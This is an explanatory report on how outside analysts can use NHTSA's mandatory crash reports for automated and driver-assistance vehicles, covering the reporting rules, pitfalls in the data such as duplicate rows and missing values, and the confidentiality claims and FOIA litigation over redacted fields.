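# How outsiders can analyse mandatory AI incident reports

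## What must companies report, and who can see it?

An incident report is a company's account to a regulator of an event in which its product was involved in harm. Since 2021, an order of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety and investigates defects, has required makers and operators of automated vehicles in the United States to file such reports. NHTSA publishes them with parts blacked out. Lawmakers have since turned to incident reporting for other AI systems. The crash reports now span more than five years and are a nationwide public test of whether outsiders can find faults in incident data that a developer supplies.

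Outsiders see less of the evidence about a crash than the company or the regulator does. The company that built the driving system may have camera footage, sensor logs and other telemetry (data the vehicle records about its own operation and can send to its maker). NHTSA receives a form with a written description of the crash, and can demand more if it decides to investigate. The public sees a redacted version of that form. An outside analyst (a journalist, academic, insurer or advocate who works independently of both the developer and the regulator) starts from the redacted form and has no power to demand the rest.

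### The Order and the companies it binds

NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 (the Order) on 29 June 2021 and served it on 108 companies, including carmakers and firms in robotics, ride-hailing and software, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The agency has amended the Order three times. It issued the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), on 24 April 2025, and that version took effect on 16 June 2025.

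The Order applies only to companies that NHTSA has named on its service list and served, unlike a regulation that covers a whole industry. NHTSA issued it under a clause of the federal vehicle safety statute that lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The agency treats driving automation, including software, as "motor vehicle equipment" under that statute. The reporting entities make vehicles, make automation equipment or operate automated vehicles, and one company can do all three. The list had 106 names in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice seeking renewed permission to collect the reports. It includes Ford, General Motors, Honda and the chip designers Nvidia and Qualcomm. Car owners, independent dealers and government bodies have no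 duties under the Order. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA already had a reporting scheme for deaths and injuries before 2021, but it was of little use for automation. *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA's written case for keeping the Order, lists the gaps. Manufacturers filed reports quarterly, and only after a third party had made a claim or alleged a defect. The reports did not identify vehicles with driving automation, and firms that only operated automated vehicles did not have to file.

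The Order covers two classes of system, based on automation levels published by SAE, an engineering standards body. Level 2 driver assistance can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must supervise continuously. An automated driving system (ADS), Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions. At Level 3, a human must be ready to take back control on request. At Level 4, the people in the car are only passengers as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather and speeds its makers designed it for. Level 5 has no such limits. A prototype belongs to the class its developers intend it to reach, so a test car with a safety driver still counts as an ADS vehicle if the finished product is meant to drive itself.

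### What triggers a report

Whether a company has to file a report depends on how the rules define a crash and a vehicle's involvement in one. A "crash" is a physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. An automated vehicle is involved, even if it touches nothing, when its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between two other cars. Near misses don't count as crashes, and NHTSA declined in 2026 to add them because of the extra burden on companies.

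The system must also have been "engaged", which means in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. An attempt to switch the system on during that window counts even if the system rejected it. The agency chose a wide window to include crashes that happened during a handover between driver and system, or when the driver was confused about which of them was driving. A company must therefore still report a crash if the system switched itself off two seconds before impact. As a result, a report that the system was engaged does not establish that it was driving at the moment of the collision.

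A company's duty to report begins when it has "notice" of a crash, which means it has received information about the crash from any source and in any form, such as telemetry, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper story. The duty applies even if the company has not verified the information or disagrees with it. But crashes that a company never hears about go unreported, and companies differ greatly in what they hear about. ADS vehicles tend to have advanced recording equipment. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the public data, warns that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner contacts the company.

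Whether a company must then report a crash, and how quickly, depends on the crash's consequences and the class of system. The Third Amendment set the following reporting triggers.

| Consequence of the crash | ADS engaged | Level 2 engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Five days | Five days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
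| An airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | Five days | Five days |
| Any vehicle involved needs a tow | Five days | No trigger |
| Property damage probably above $1,000 | Monthly | No trigger |
| Lesser damage, and the ADS vehicle was alone or struck something | Monthly | No trigger |
| Lesser damage, and another vehicle struck the ADS vehicle | No trigger | No trigger |

The five days are calendar days from notice. Monthly reports are due on the fifteenth of the month after notice. NHTSA set the rule in the bottom row to filter out the many minor incidents in which another driver hits a stationary automated car, because in its experience "fender benders" seldom give it anything to act on. Earlier versions of the Order had different triggers and deadlines, so the data series has a break in June 2025.

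When several reporting entities share responsibility for a vehicle, only one of them now has to report, unless another has materially different information. If a company that has filed a five-day report learns something materially new about any of nine listed fields, it must update the report by the fifteenth of the following month. These fields include the severity of injuries, whether the system was engaged, and the written description. According to NHTSA's web page, the company does not have to take further steps to gather details after the first filing.

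NHTSA expects about 3,700 five-day reports a year on Level 2 crashes, 2,800 five-day reports on ADS crashes and 2,600 monthly ADS reports. It expects companies to update only 9% of the five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on ADS crashes. If this is right, the only account on file for more than nine in ten serious crashes will be the one the company wrote in the first days after it heard of the crash. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of work, with one hour from an engineer and twenty minutes each from an engineering manager, an information manager and a lawyer.

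### What reaches the public

NHTSA posts the reports as spreadsheet files, one for ADS, one for Level 2 and one for crashes where the company did not specify which kind of system was engaged. It aims to update them monthly. Each row gives the company's name, the vehicle's make, model and model year, the month of the crash, the type of road, the object struck and the narrative, a free-text field where the company describes what happened. With few exceptions, the agency reproduces what the company typed. It adds five fields, including one identifier that links reports about the same crash and another that links crashes of the same vehicle. Both can fail when a company omits the vehicle's identification number or enters it incorrectly.

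The agency removes personal information, along with the day of the crash and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number. Companies may also ask to withhold three fields as confidential business information (CBI), claiming that disclosure would harm them commercially: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was within its ODD, and the narrative.

Unlike the regulator's record, the public one therefore lacks the redacted fields and anything companies and the agency tell each other outside the form. Those exchanges may be extensive. When NHTSA extended its deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, one reason it gave was that most companies contact it directly right after a noteworthy crash, without waiting to file the formal report. This makes the form less urgent for the agency, but outside analysts still have only the form.

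### An early warning, and what outsiders want from it

NHTSA describes the Order as an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. A report is meant to notify the agency of a crash and provide enough information for it to decide whether to look further. The agency can then inspect the vehicle, send the company mandatory questions, open a defect investigation or seek a recall. The agency says that Level 2 reports alone have informed numerous investigations. On this view, it matters little if a report lacks detail, because the agency can request more later.

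Many outside analysts also want to use these files to compare systems, to see whether one company's cars crash more than another's, or more than human drivers. NHTSA explicitly rejects that use, writing that the Order is not at present designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. Others look for a systematic failure, a fault that recurs under the same conditions because of how the system is built or used. NHTSA has a weaker case for calling this a misuse of the data, because it promoted the purpose itself. When it announced the Order in 2021, it said the ADS data might reveal "common patterns in driverless vehicle crashes or systematic problems in operation", and it made the same argument for renewal in 2026 in nearly the same words.

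Both kinds of work need a count of events, a measure of exposure, comparable definitions and evidence of cause. The Order provides some of these much better than others.

The count is the strongest of the four, but it includes only crashes that companies knew about and that met a reporting trigger. A manufacturer whose cars automatically report every airbag deployment can look worse than one that relies on customers to call.

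Exposure is the amount of use during which incidents could occur, usually miles driven. Suppose one fleet reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over 1 million. The first fleet had more crashes, but it had two per million miles while the second had ten. The Order does not require companies to submit mileage or even the number of vehicles on the road. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage, saying that this would change the programme's focus and increase its burden, and that it could still obtain the figure in an investigation. That would not give outside analysts the figure.

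The scheme covers more than a hundred companies, and all of them use the same form and the same definitions of "crash" and "engaged". However, the totals for ADS and Level 2 vehicles aren't comparable, because a crash that only dents a bumper can be reportable for an ADS vehicle but not for a Level 2 car.

The reports contain the least evidence about causes. Companies are asked for some facts about the scene and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), but NHTSA turned down requests for more detail, such as signal timing or a finer classification of the ODD, and directed companies to the narrative for anything else relevant. An outsider who wants to know why a system failed therefore depends mainly on the narrative, the ODD field and the software version, which are the three fields that companies may ask to keep confidential.

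The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Consumer Reports and the transport departments of Texas and Virginia were among those who commented on NHTSA's 2026 request. Some commenters asked for a database better suited to research. NHTSA replied that research was not the Order's primary goal, but that it would consider ways of presenting the data to help the public review them.

### How long the Order will last

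The reporting duty runs for three years from the date of the Third Amendment, until April 2028. The law firm Honigman wrote in 2025 that the Order would expire in April 2026, which is three years after the second amendment of April 2023, but the Third Amendment restarted the three-year period.

The Order also depends on clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs this clearance before it collects such information, and nobody has to answer a request that lacks a valid clearance number. OMB last approved the crash reports on 6 March 2023, for three years. In early March 2026, NHTSA requested an "extension" of a current approval in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). By late May it was requesting the "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the clearance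 had lapsed in between. If so, a company accused of failing to report during the gap could argue that it should not have to pay a penalty. Comments to OMB on the May request were due in late June 2026, and a new three-year clearance would outlast the Order's present term.

NHTSA plans to replace the Order with a permanent regulation (RIN 2127-AM63), and outside analysts have most to gain from this change. In the 2025 plan that Honigman quotes, the agency said it might widen the range of reportable incidents and require "reporting of deployed fleet numbers and vehicle miles traveled", the exposure data that it later declined to add to the Order. It meant to publish a proposal in November 2025. In May 2026 it wrote only of what might happen "if" it published one, and Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that the rule was still listed as a planned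 proposal in the federal rulemaking agenda of 7 July 2026.

On 25 June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, which could have been another source of public data. Developers of automated vehicles who joined the voluntary programme would have reported to the agency and disclosed information to the public. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), the agency judged that newer initiatives, including a wider programme of exemptions from vehicle standards, served its aims better.

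## What does a crash report contain, and why are crashes hard to count?

Each row in NHTSA's public file is one version of one company's report, so a single crash can fill several rows. Counting rows therefore overstates the number of crashes, and the error is larger for some companies and some kinds of crash than for others.

### The columns

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the data dictionary for the public file, defines 137 columns. It covers reports that companies filed before the Third Amendment took effect in June 2025. The amendment cut some columns that NHTSA did not consider critical to safety, but the main groups of columns remain.

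| Group | What the columns record |
|---|---|
| Report | Report ID, version number, company, type of report, month of submission |
| Vehicle | Make, model, model year, part of the identification number, odometer reading, who was responsible for driving |
| System | Version, type of system engaged, whether the vehicle was within its ODD |
| Source of notice | How the company first heard of the crash: telemetry, a complaint, police, its own staff, testing, the media or another source |
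| Time and place | Month, time of day, city, state, type of road, surface, speed limit, lighting, weather |
| Movements | What each party was doing before the crash, the automated vehicle's speed, what it touched |
| Damage | Whether there was property damage, airbag deployments, tows, points of contact on each vehicle |
| Injury | The worst injury that anyone confirmed or alleged |
| Evidence | Whether video, a police report or crash-recorder data exist, and who is investigating |
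| Narrative | The company's own description, up to 4,000 characters |

Many of the entries come from fixed menus, so an analyst can often work out the outline of a crash without the narrative. If the automated vehicle was "Stopped", the other car was "Proceeding Straight" and the contact was at the automated vehicle's rear, then the other car probably ran into the back of it. The menu entries don't show why the automated vehicle had stopped. It may have been waiting at a red light or braking for something that wasn't there.

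A few columns are easy to misread. "Mileage" is the odometer reading of the car in the crash, not the distance the company's fleet drove. The file has columns for the street address and coordinates, but NHTSA blacks out entries that could identify someone. The evidence columns can show that video of a crash exists, but the file doesn't include the video.

### Several rows for one crash

When a company updates a report, NHTSA's system adds the new version as a separate row with the same Report ID and keeps the old row. Before June 2025, a company had to report a crash involving a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user within one day, then file an update within ten days even if it had learned nothing new. Such a crash normally had at least two rows, while a crash that only scraped a bumper might have one, from a monthly report. Counting rows from those years therefore overstates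 both the total number of crashes and the share that were serious.

Different companies could also report the same crash. For example, if one company operated a test car for the developer of its driving system, both would probably hear of a crash and might have to report it. NHTSA found that such duplicates had "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion. Since June 2025 one company's report has usually been enough, so the number of rows per crash should have fallen.

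NHTSA adds a column called Same Incident ID to match reports from different companies, and generates the ID from the information in each report. It warns that the ID can differ even between two versions of the same report if the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. In 2023 NHTSA also added a column where a company names any others that should be reporting the same crash. The Third Amendment encourages a company that knows of another report to give that report's ID in the narrative, but this helps outsiders only if the narrative isn't redacted.

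Some duplicates came from the way NHTSA published the data. According to the dictionary's change log, in releases shortly before November 2023, versions of the same report could end up in different files, with separate files for ADS, Level 2 and everything else. An analyst who removed repeats within each file, then added the three totals, would still have counted some reports twice. NHTSA has since put all versions of a report into the file where the latest version belongs. It has also restored narratives that its software had cut short, added a report from the robotaxi company Zoox that a system fault had left out, and merged entries for companies such as Kia and Lucid that had appeared under more than one name. The same code can therefore produce different counts on different releases, so anyone who publishes a count should say which release they used.

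The 2025 amendment also split the reports by filing date. Those filed before 16 June 2025 are in an archive, and those filed since then are in the current files. If a company filed a report in May 2025 and updated it in July, an analyst may find one version in each place.

### Blanks, unknowns and allegations

Of the 137 columns, 27 exist only to record that other information is unknown. A blank is different from an "unknown", and its meaning depends on the column. In the rain column, a "Y" means the company reported rain, and a blank means only that it did not. The weather may have been dry, or the company may not have known. In the columns about the other party's movements, a blank means the company reported no other party. Columns that NHTSA added in May 2023 have no data for earlier reports. An analyst who reads every blank as "no" will overcount dry roads and undercount hazards.

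Many unknowns come from the Order's short deadlines, which require a company to report what it has heard before checking it. NHTSA gives the example of a manufacturer whose telemetry reports an airbag deployment almost at once, when the manufacturer may not yet know whether anyone was hurt, whether the passengers wore seat belts or what condition the road was in. The manufacturer must update the injury entry if it learns something materially new. But road surface, speed, software version and ODD are not among the nine fields that trigger an update, so an "unknown" in those columns can remain permanently.

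Which details are missing also depends on how the company learned of the crash. Telemetry can show the vehicle's speed but usually not whether anyone was hurt, while a customer's complaint may describe a broken wrist and leave out the speed. If an analyst deletes every row without a speed, the data will lose a larger share of crashes from companies that depend on complaints than from other companies.

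The injury column has its own problems. In 2023 NHTSA renamed it from "Highest Injury Severity" to "Highest Injury Severity Alleged", because a company has to enter an injury that someone claims, whether or not a doctor has confirmed it. The levels depend mostly on what treatment the person received:

- "Minor" is a possible injury that needed no medical treatment.
- "Moderate" means that the person sought treatment, but not in hospital or as an emergency.
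- "Serious" means that the injury required hospitalisation or emergency treatment.
- "Fatality" means that someone died, or allegedly died.

A sprained neck could fall under any of the first three categories, depending on where the person went afterwards. Each report lists only the worst injury to anyone involved, so ten "Serious" crashes could mean ten injured people or thirty. "No Injuries Reported" means only that the company has heard of no injuries, so someone may still have been hurt.

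### Names for software versions

The version column is hard to use for comparing crashes before and after a software update, because NHTSA's 2021 form had a single box for hardware and software version numbers and companies filled it in differently. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) prints three rows from the raw file. Waymo's version is "5th Gen", which is a generation of the technology. Lucid's is "Level 2", which is a class of automation, and Tesla's is "0", which has no clear meaning.

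In 2023 NHTSA split the box into separate columns for the system, hardware and software versions, but companies could still enter any text in each. If a company entered one release as "4.2", "v4.2" and "Release 4.2", a program would treat it as three versions and divide the crashes among them, making a fault in that release look less serious. An analyst can standardise the spellings by hand, but can't recover a version number if the company entered only "Level 2".

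### Companies that hear about more crashes

Companies learn of crashes in different ways. In the same three rows, Waymo and Tesla learned of theirs through telemetry, and Lucid learned of its crash from the media.

Before a Level 2 crash can appear in the file, the manufacturer must hear about it and have some indication that driver assistance was engaged. NHTSA notes that if a car records little data and its owner doesn't mention that the system was on, the crash may never appear. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 Level 2 crashes in a year that should be in the file. The first has good telemetry and reports 90. The second hears about 30 from its customers, who mention driver assistance in only 20 cases. The file shows 90 crashes for the first carmaker and 20 for the second, although both had 100.

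The same thing can happen within one company over time. If a carmaker fits better telemetry to its new models, its count will rise even if the new cars are just as safe. Telemetry can also detect some kinds of crash more reliably than others. A system that alerts the manufacturer when an airbag deploys may miss a crash in which the car knocks down a pedestrian without setting off the airbag.

An analyst can use the source columns to see the problem, but not to correct it. The columns can show that one company learns of nearly all its crashes by telemetry and another learns of almost none that way, which is a good reason not to compare the two, but they can't show how many crashes the second company missed. They also record only the first source, so when telemetry arrives first, a later police report or complaint isn't recorded there. The problem is smaller in comparisons between two ADS operators,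 because their vehicles generally record more.

### Why trends across June 2025 mislead

The Order's reporting triggers and deadlines have changed more than once. The August 2021 version gave companies one day to file an initial report in the most urgent category and ten days to update it (Buchalter, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies*, 2023). NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) took effect on 15 May 2023. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) considered a new five-day report its most significant change for ADS companies. The Third Amendment then changed which crashes enter the file.

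| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 crash where a tow is the only trigger | Reportable | Not reportable |
| ADS crash with minor damage | Reportable | Reportable if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS vehicle was alone or struck something |
| Crash involving a vulnerable road user | Reportable if one was involved | Reportable on this ground only if a vehicle struck one |
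| Death or trip to hospital | Report in one day, update within ten | Report in five days, update only if there is material news |
| Several companies responsible | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

These changes can create a trend in reported crashes even when the crash rate stays the same. Suppose a carmaker hears of 100 Level 2 crashes a month that are reportable under the old rules, 30 of them only because a car needed a tow. From June 2025 it reports the other 70, a 30% drop, though its cars crash as often as before.

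Percentages can mislead too. Suppose an ADS operator has 100 crashes a month, ten of them with injuries, and the new rules exclude 40 minor bumps in which another driver hit the ADS vehicle. The reported total falls to 60 and the share of crashes with injuries rises from 10% to 17%, so safety could seem to have improved or worsened even though the crashes themselves haven't changed.

An analyst can partly repair the series by applying the new, narrower rules to the old reports. This works fairly well for Level 2. The older file has columns for airbags, injuries and what the car hit, so an analyst can drop most of the crashes where a tow was the only trigger. It doesn't work for minor ADS crashes, because the older file records property damage only as "Yes", "No" or "Unknown", so an analyst can't tell which crashes caused less than $1,000 of damage. A long-run ADS series is therefore safer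 if it includes only crashes with a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a tow, which were reportable before and after the change.

The definition of "crash" has not changed since 2021. In 2026, NHTSA said it was keeping the 30-second window partly so that new reports could be compared with earlier ones.

NHTSA's own charts don't reliably avoid this problem. They used to classify crashes by whether the vehicle had an ADS, but now classify them by which type of system was engaged. NHTSA says companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, and vice versa, and that it is working with them on corrections. The charts also leave out reports where the type of system is unknown. Totals copied from the website in early 2025 and in 2026 may therefore differ only because crashes were labelled differently.

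The most recent months in any series usually look safer than they were, because some reports have yet to arrive. A company's deadline runs from the day it hears of a crash, and some customers complain weeks later. The file gives both the month of the crash and the month the company received notice, so an analyst can measure the usual delay and leave out the months that are still incomplete.

### How researchers have cleaned the file

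Palit and colleagues looked for common patterns in crashes that companies reported from 2021 to July 2024. They started with 2,703 rows and 137 columns, then cut the columns to 36 by combining those that held similar information. Much of that reduction is harmless, because the raw file uses 39 columns for the source of notice, the weather and the points of contact, and the researchers needed only four for the same information.

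They then removed rows with a repeated Report ID and dropped any column with more than half its values missing. In the remaining columns, they filled missing numbers with the most common value and wrote "Unknown" where a category was missing. After further changes, they had 2,380 rows and 31 columns.

Some of these choices affect the results. Removing repeats by Report ID deals with updates, but leaves two rows when two companies reported the same crash under different IDs. It also matters which version is kept, because the first usually has the most gaps. Filling gaps with the most common number is riskier than leaving them empty. If the most common speed in the file were zero, every car of unknown speed would be recorded as stationary. The researchers also list the day of the month among their variables, although NHTSA publishes only the month and year. Some spreadsheet programs convert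 an entry such as "JUN-22", meaning June 2022, to 22 June, which may be where the variable came from.

The study combined ADS and Level 2 crashes into one dataset and found that airbags had deployed in most of them. This is at least partly because an airbag deployment is one of the few things that makes a Level 2 crash reportable. The finding therefore doesn't show that most crashes with driver assistance are violent enough to set off an airbag.

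*Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict how badly people are hurt in crashes. It uses only ADS crashes, with 1,477 records at "incident level", meaning one for each crash instead of one for each report. Duplicates are especially harmful for this kind of prediction. If one report of a crash is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the crash. Severe injuries are also so rare in these data that a few repeated reports could noticeably change the results.

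The totals of 2,380 and 1,477 cover different sets of crashes, because only the first includes Level 2 crashes.

### Six rows, three crashes

The following invented example shows how to identify distinct crashes from reports. All six rows are ADS reports from spring 2025, when several companies still had to report the same crash.

| Row | Report ID, version | Company | Crash | Same Incident ID | Same Vehicle ID | Injury alleged |
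|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 501, v1 | Carmaker | March, 18:20, Austin, cyclist | A | V1 | Unknown |
| 2 | 501, v2 | Carmaker | March, 18:20, Austin, cyclist | A | V1 | Minor |
| 3 | 530, v1 | Software developer | March, 18:20, Austin, cyclist | A | V1 | Moderate |
| 4 | 544, v1 | Fleet operator | April, 09:05, Phoenix, van | B | V2 | No Injuries Reported |
| 5 | 552, v1 | Sensor supplier | April, 09:10, Phoenix, van | C | Blank | Unknown |
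| 6 | 560, v1 | Fleet operator | April, 21:40, Phoenix, pole | D | V2 | No Injuries Reported |

1. Keep only the latest version of each Report ID. Row 2 replaces row 1, which leaves five rows.
2. Treat reports with the same Same Incident ID as one crash. Rows 2 and 3 come from different companies but share the identifier A, which leaves four crashes.
3. Where the vehicle's identity is missing, compare the month, time, city and object struck, and read the narratives. The supplier in row 5 did not give an identification number, so NHTSA's system failed to match its report with row 4. The other details agree to within five minutes, which leaves three crashes.
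4. Do not merge reports just because they involve the same vehicle. Rows 4 and 6 concern one car, but it hit a van in the morning and a pole at night.
5. Where merged reports disagree, prefer a known value to "Unknown", keep the worst alleged injury and make a note of the conflict. The cyclist's injury goes down as "Moderate".

The third rule requires judgement because the public file doesn't give the day of the crash. Rows 4 and 5 could be two collisions with two vans on different April mornings, which is more likely in a city with hundreds of automated cars on the road. If the narratives don't show whether the rows describe the same crash, the most an analyst can say is "three or four crashes". Removing repeats by Report ID alone, as Palit and colleagues did, would give five.

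## What can companies keep confidential, and on what legal grounds?

Most of the Level 2 reports in NHTSA's public file have no readable narrative, so an analyst can't use the company's description to check whether two rows describe the same crash or to learn what went wrong. This is mainly because Tesla, in nearly every report, asks NHTSA to withhold all three fields that companies may claim as confidential business information (CBI): the system version, the operational design domain (ODD) field and the narrative. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the withheld text in 2024. In March 2026 a federal court let the agency keep Tesla's versions and narratives secret, but found that NHTSA had not justified withholding the ODD field.

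### How a company makes a claim

The Order rules out confidentiality for every other field on the form. NHTSA's reason is that police forces and its own crash databases already make the same kind of information public. For the three remaining fields, a company has to use the agency's general procedure for business secrets, known as Part 512. The current text is in eCFR's *Confidential Business Information* (2003), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The procedure has five steps:

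1. The company marks the field as CBI on the report form. In the narrative, it puts brackets around the text it wants withheld.
2. It sends NHTSA's chief counsel, the agency's top lawyer, a complete copy of the report and a copy without the claimed text.
3. It attaches a certificate and a justification. If the claim rests on competitive harm, the company must describe the harm and explain why it would be substantial. It must also state how long the secrecy should last.
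4. The chief counsel grants or refuses the claim, in whole or in part.
5. After a refusal, the company normally has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration. If it loses again, NHTSA can publish the text after another 20 working days, unless a court orders otherwise.

A properly filed claim keeps the text hidden until the chief counsel decides on it, which can take a long time. If someone has requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the chief counsel has 20 working days to decide, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and can extend either period. If nobody has, the only limit is "a reasonable period of time", at the chief counsel's discretion.

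So a redaction in the public file doesn't show that NHTSA has agreed with the company. Where a narrative is missing, the file has the words "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION". NHTSA likewise wrote in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its May notice about renewing the Order, that it redacts information "claimed to be CBI". An outsider can't tell an approved claim from one that no official has examined.

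Under the Order, companies must limit their confidentiality requests to the specific information that the law protects, and under Part 512 the chief counsel may refuse a claim that rests on general assertions. But Part 512 also lets a company use one certificate and one justification for many items, so it can claim confidentiality for a thousand narratives without justifying each one separately.

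The chief counsel can also reopen a claim that the agency has already granted, for example because the facts or the law have changed or because time has passed. This could matter for old crash reports, since rivals presumably learn less from a software version that a carmaker replaced four years ago than from one released last month. NHTSA wrote in May 2026 that it would keep reviewing redacted material to see whether it could release more.

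Companies use the same procedure for what they send NHTSA after the initial report, so their answers to the agency's requests for more detail can also stay confidential. On 9 March 2026, Tesla asked the chief counsel to withhold material it had supplied about eight reported crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). An earlier letter, *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), makes a similar request for Tesla's answers in NHTSA's audit query into the company's late crash reports.

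### Personal data

NHTSA removes personal data whether or not the company asks. It does so under Exemption 6 of FOIA, which covers personnel, medical and similar files whose release would be a "clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". The agency applies the exemption to the exact location of a crash, because someone could combine an address with a local news story and work out who was hurt.

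Exemption 6 requires a court to weigh privacy against the public's interest in the information, but the exemption for business secrets does not. In a 1999 case about drug safety records, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the public benefits of disclosure could not override a valid claim of commercial confidentiality. A crash's street address, withheld for privacy, could therefore become public because it helps people study road safety, but that reason alone would not be enough to release a narrative withheld as a business secret.

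State governments have no special access to redacted information. NHTSA says that federal law forbids it to give confidential business information or personal data to any third party, including a state. The Texas transport department gets the same redacted file as a journalist, even for crashes on Texas roads.

### When business information counts as confidential

FOIA gives anyone the right to request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company. The statute doesn't define "confidential", and the courts have changed its meaning.

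From 1974, the appeals court in Washington applied a test based on harm. Information that a company had to submit was confidential only if releasing it would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. Part 512 still contains this test.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement that owners of information prove substantial competitive harm to keep it confidential under the Freedom of Information Act. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments, and a grocers' trade association went to court to keep the figures secret. The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government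 under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information could be confidential without that assurance.

NHTSA drafted the Order with this decision in mind. It told companies that it intended to publish everything outside the three fields and gave them "no assurance" that this information would be kept confidential, citing *Argus Leader* in the next sentence. A company therefore could not argue that NHTSA had promised to keep a crash's weather or road type private. The position is less clear for the three fields where NHTSA allows confidentiality claims.

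Harm is still relevant because Congress amended FOIA in 2016 so that an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The newspaper's request was older than the amendment, so the Supreme Court didn't have to apply it. Lower courts have since disagreed about what the amendment requires for business information. A federal judge in California held in 2019 that publication always harms the protected interest, because the information stops being private. If that is right, the amendment adds almost nothing to Exemption 4. Other judges have required evidence of real commercial damage.

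### The early warning dispute

NHTSA had already been through a long dispute over similar safety data. After a series of fatal Firestone tyre failures, Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, which led NHTSA to require regular "early warning" data from manufacturers. The data include consumer complaints, warranty claims, field reports in which dealers or company staff describe product problems, and claims about deaths, injuries and property damage.

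NHTSA decided which types of data were confidential for the whole industry at once. Under its rule, reproduced in vLex's *Confidential business information*, claims about deaths and injuries would be public, but NHTSA would withhold consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports under FOIA's Exemption 4. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued to open more of the data. The Rubber Manufacturers Association, which represented tyre makers, argued that the TREAD Act itself prohibited NHTSA from releasing any of the data under FOIA.

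In July 2008 the appeals court in Washington rejected the tyre makers' argument. The decision could make the data available to consumer watchdogs and journalists, according to Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008). But Part 512 still lists early warning data that NHTSA treats as confidential without an individual request, including complaints, warranty claims and field reports.

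Deciding confidentiality by type of data gave every manufacturer the same rule and let the public comment on it before it took effect. NHTSA similarly ruled out claims of confidential business information (CBI) for most of the crash report form. But it let each company choose whether to claim confidentiality for the remaining three fields, so an analyst can read a Ford narrative but not a Tesla one.

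### The Washington Post's suit

The Post sued NHTSA on 9 May 2024, according to the docket at Law360, a legal news service. It wanted the unredacted crash data for vehicles with driver assistance. Tesla joined the case on NHTSA's side to defend the redactions.

Tesla made two arguments about harm in a June 2025 motion, which Byron Hurd quotes in *Elon Musk’s Tesla Cries ‘Competitive Harm’ Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure* (2025). The first was that rivals could learn from Tesla's experience instead of spending heavily on their own development. If they knew which hardware and software version each car was using, they could "assess the efficacy" of each one.

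Tesla's second argument was about its reputation. It said competitors could "draw speculative conclusions about the quality" of a version or feature and use them to promote their own products. Those conclusions might well be wrong, because a crash report may reflect only a preliminary investigation. Tesla's wording fits older case law in Washington, which counted harm from a competitor's use of the information but not from embarrassing publicity. Tesla therefore presented the danger as what rivals would do with the reports, although much of the damage would come from customers who read them and bought another car.

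The Post argued that much of the information was not secret, because Tesla owners can see details of their own cars in a phone app or on the touchscreen. It also argued that the public had an interest in knowing where the crashes happened.

The court ruled on 25 March 2026, considering the two parts of the test separately. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) summarises the decision in detail.

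NHTSA had relied on the companies' requests for secrecy, and its own decisions to grant them, to show that the information was confidential. The court found that these might indicate how a company treats its information but were not enough without further evidence. NHTSA therefore had not justified redacting information from manufacturers other than Tesla. Tesla had supplied evidence about how it handles crash data, which was enough to show confidentiality for at least some of its fields.

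The court also held that the test is how the particular company customarily treats the information, not how the industry does, so the Post could not defeat Tesla's claim by showing that other carmakers publish similar information. The fact that owners can see data from their own cars did not defeat the claim either, because Tesla had given the government the data in aggregate. An owner knows which software was running in one car, but the full file would link software versions to thousands of crashes.

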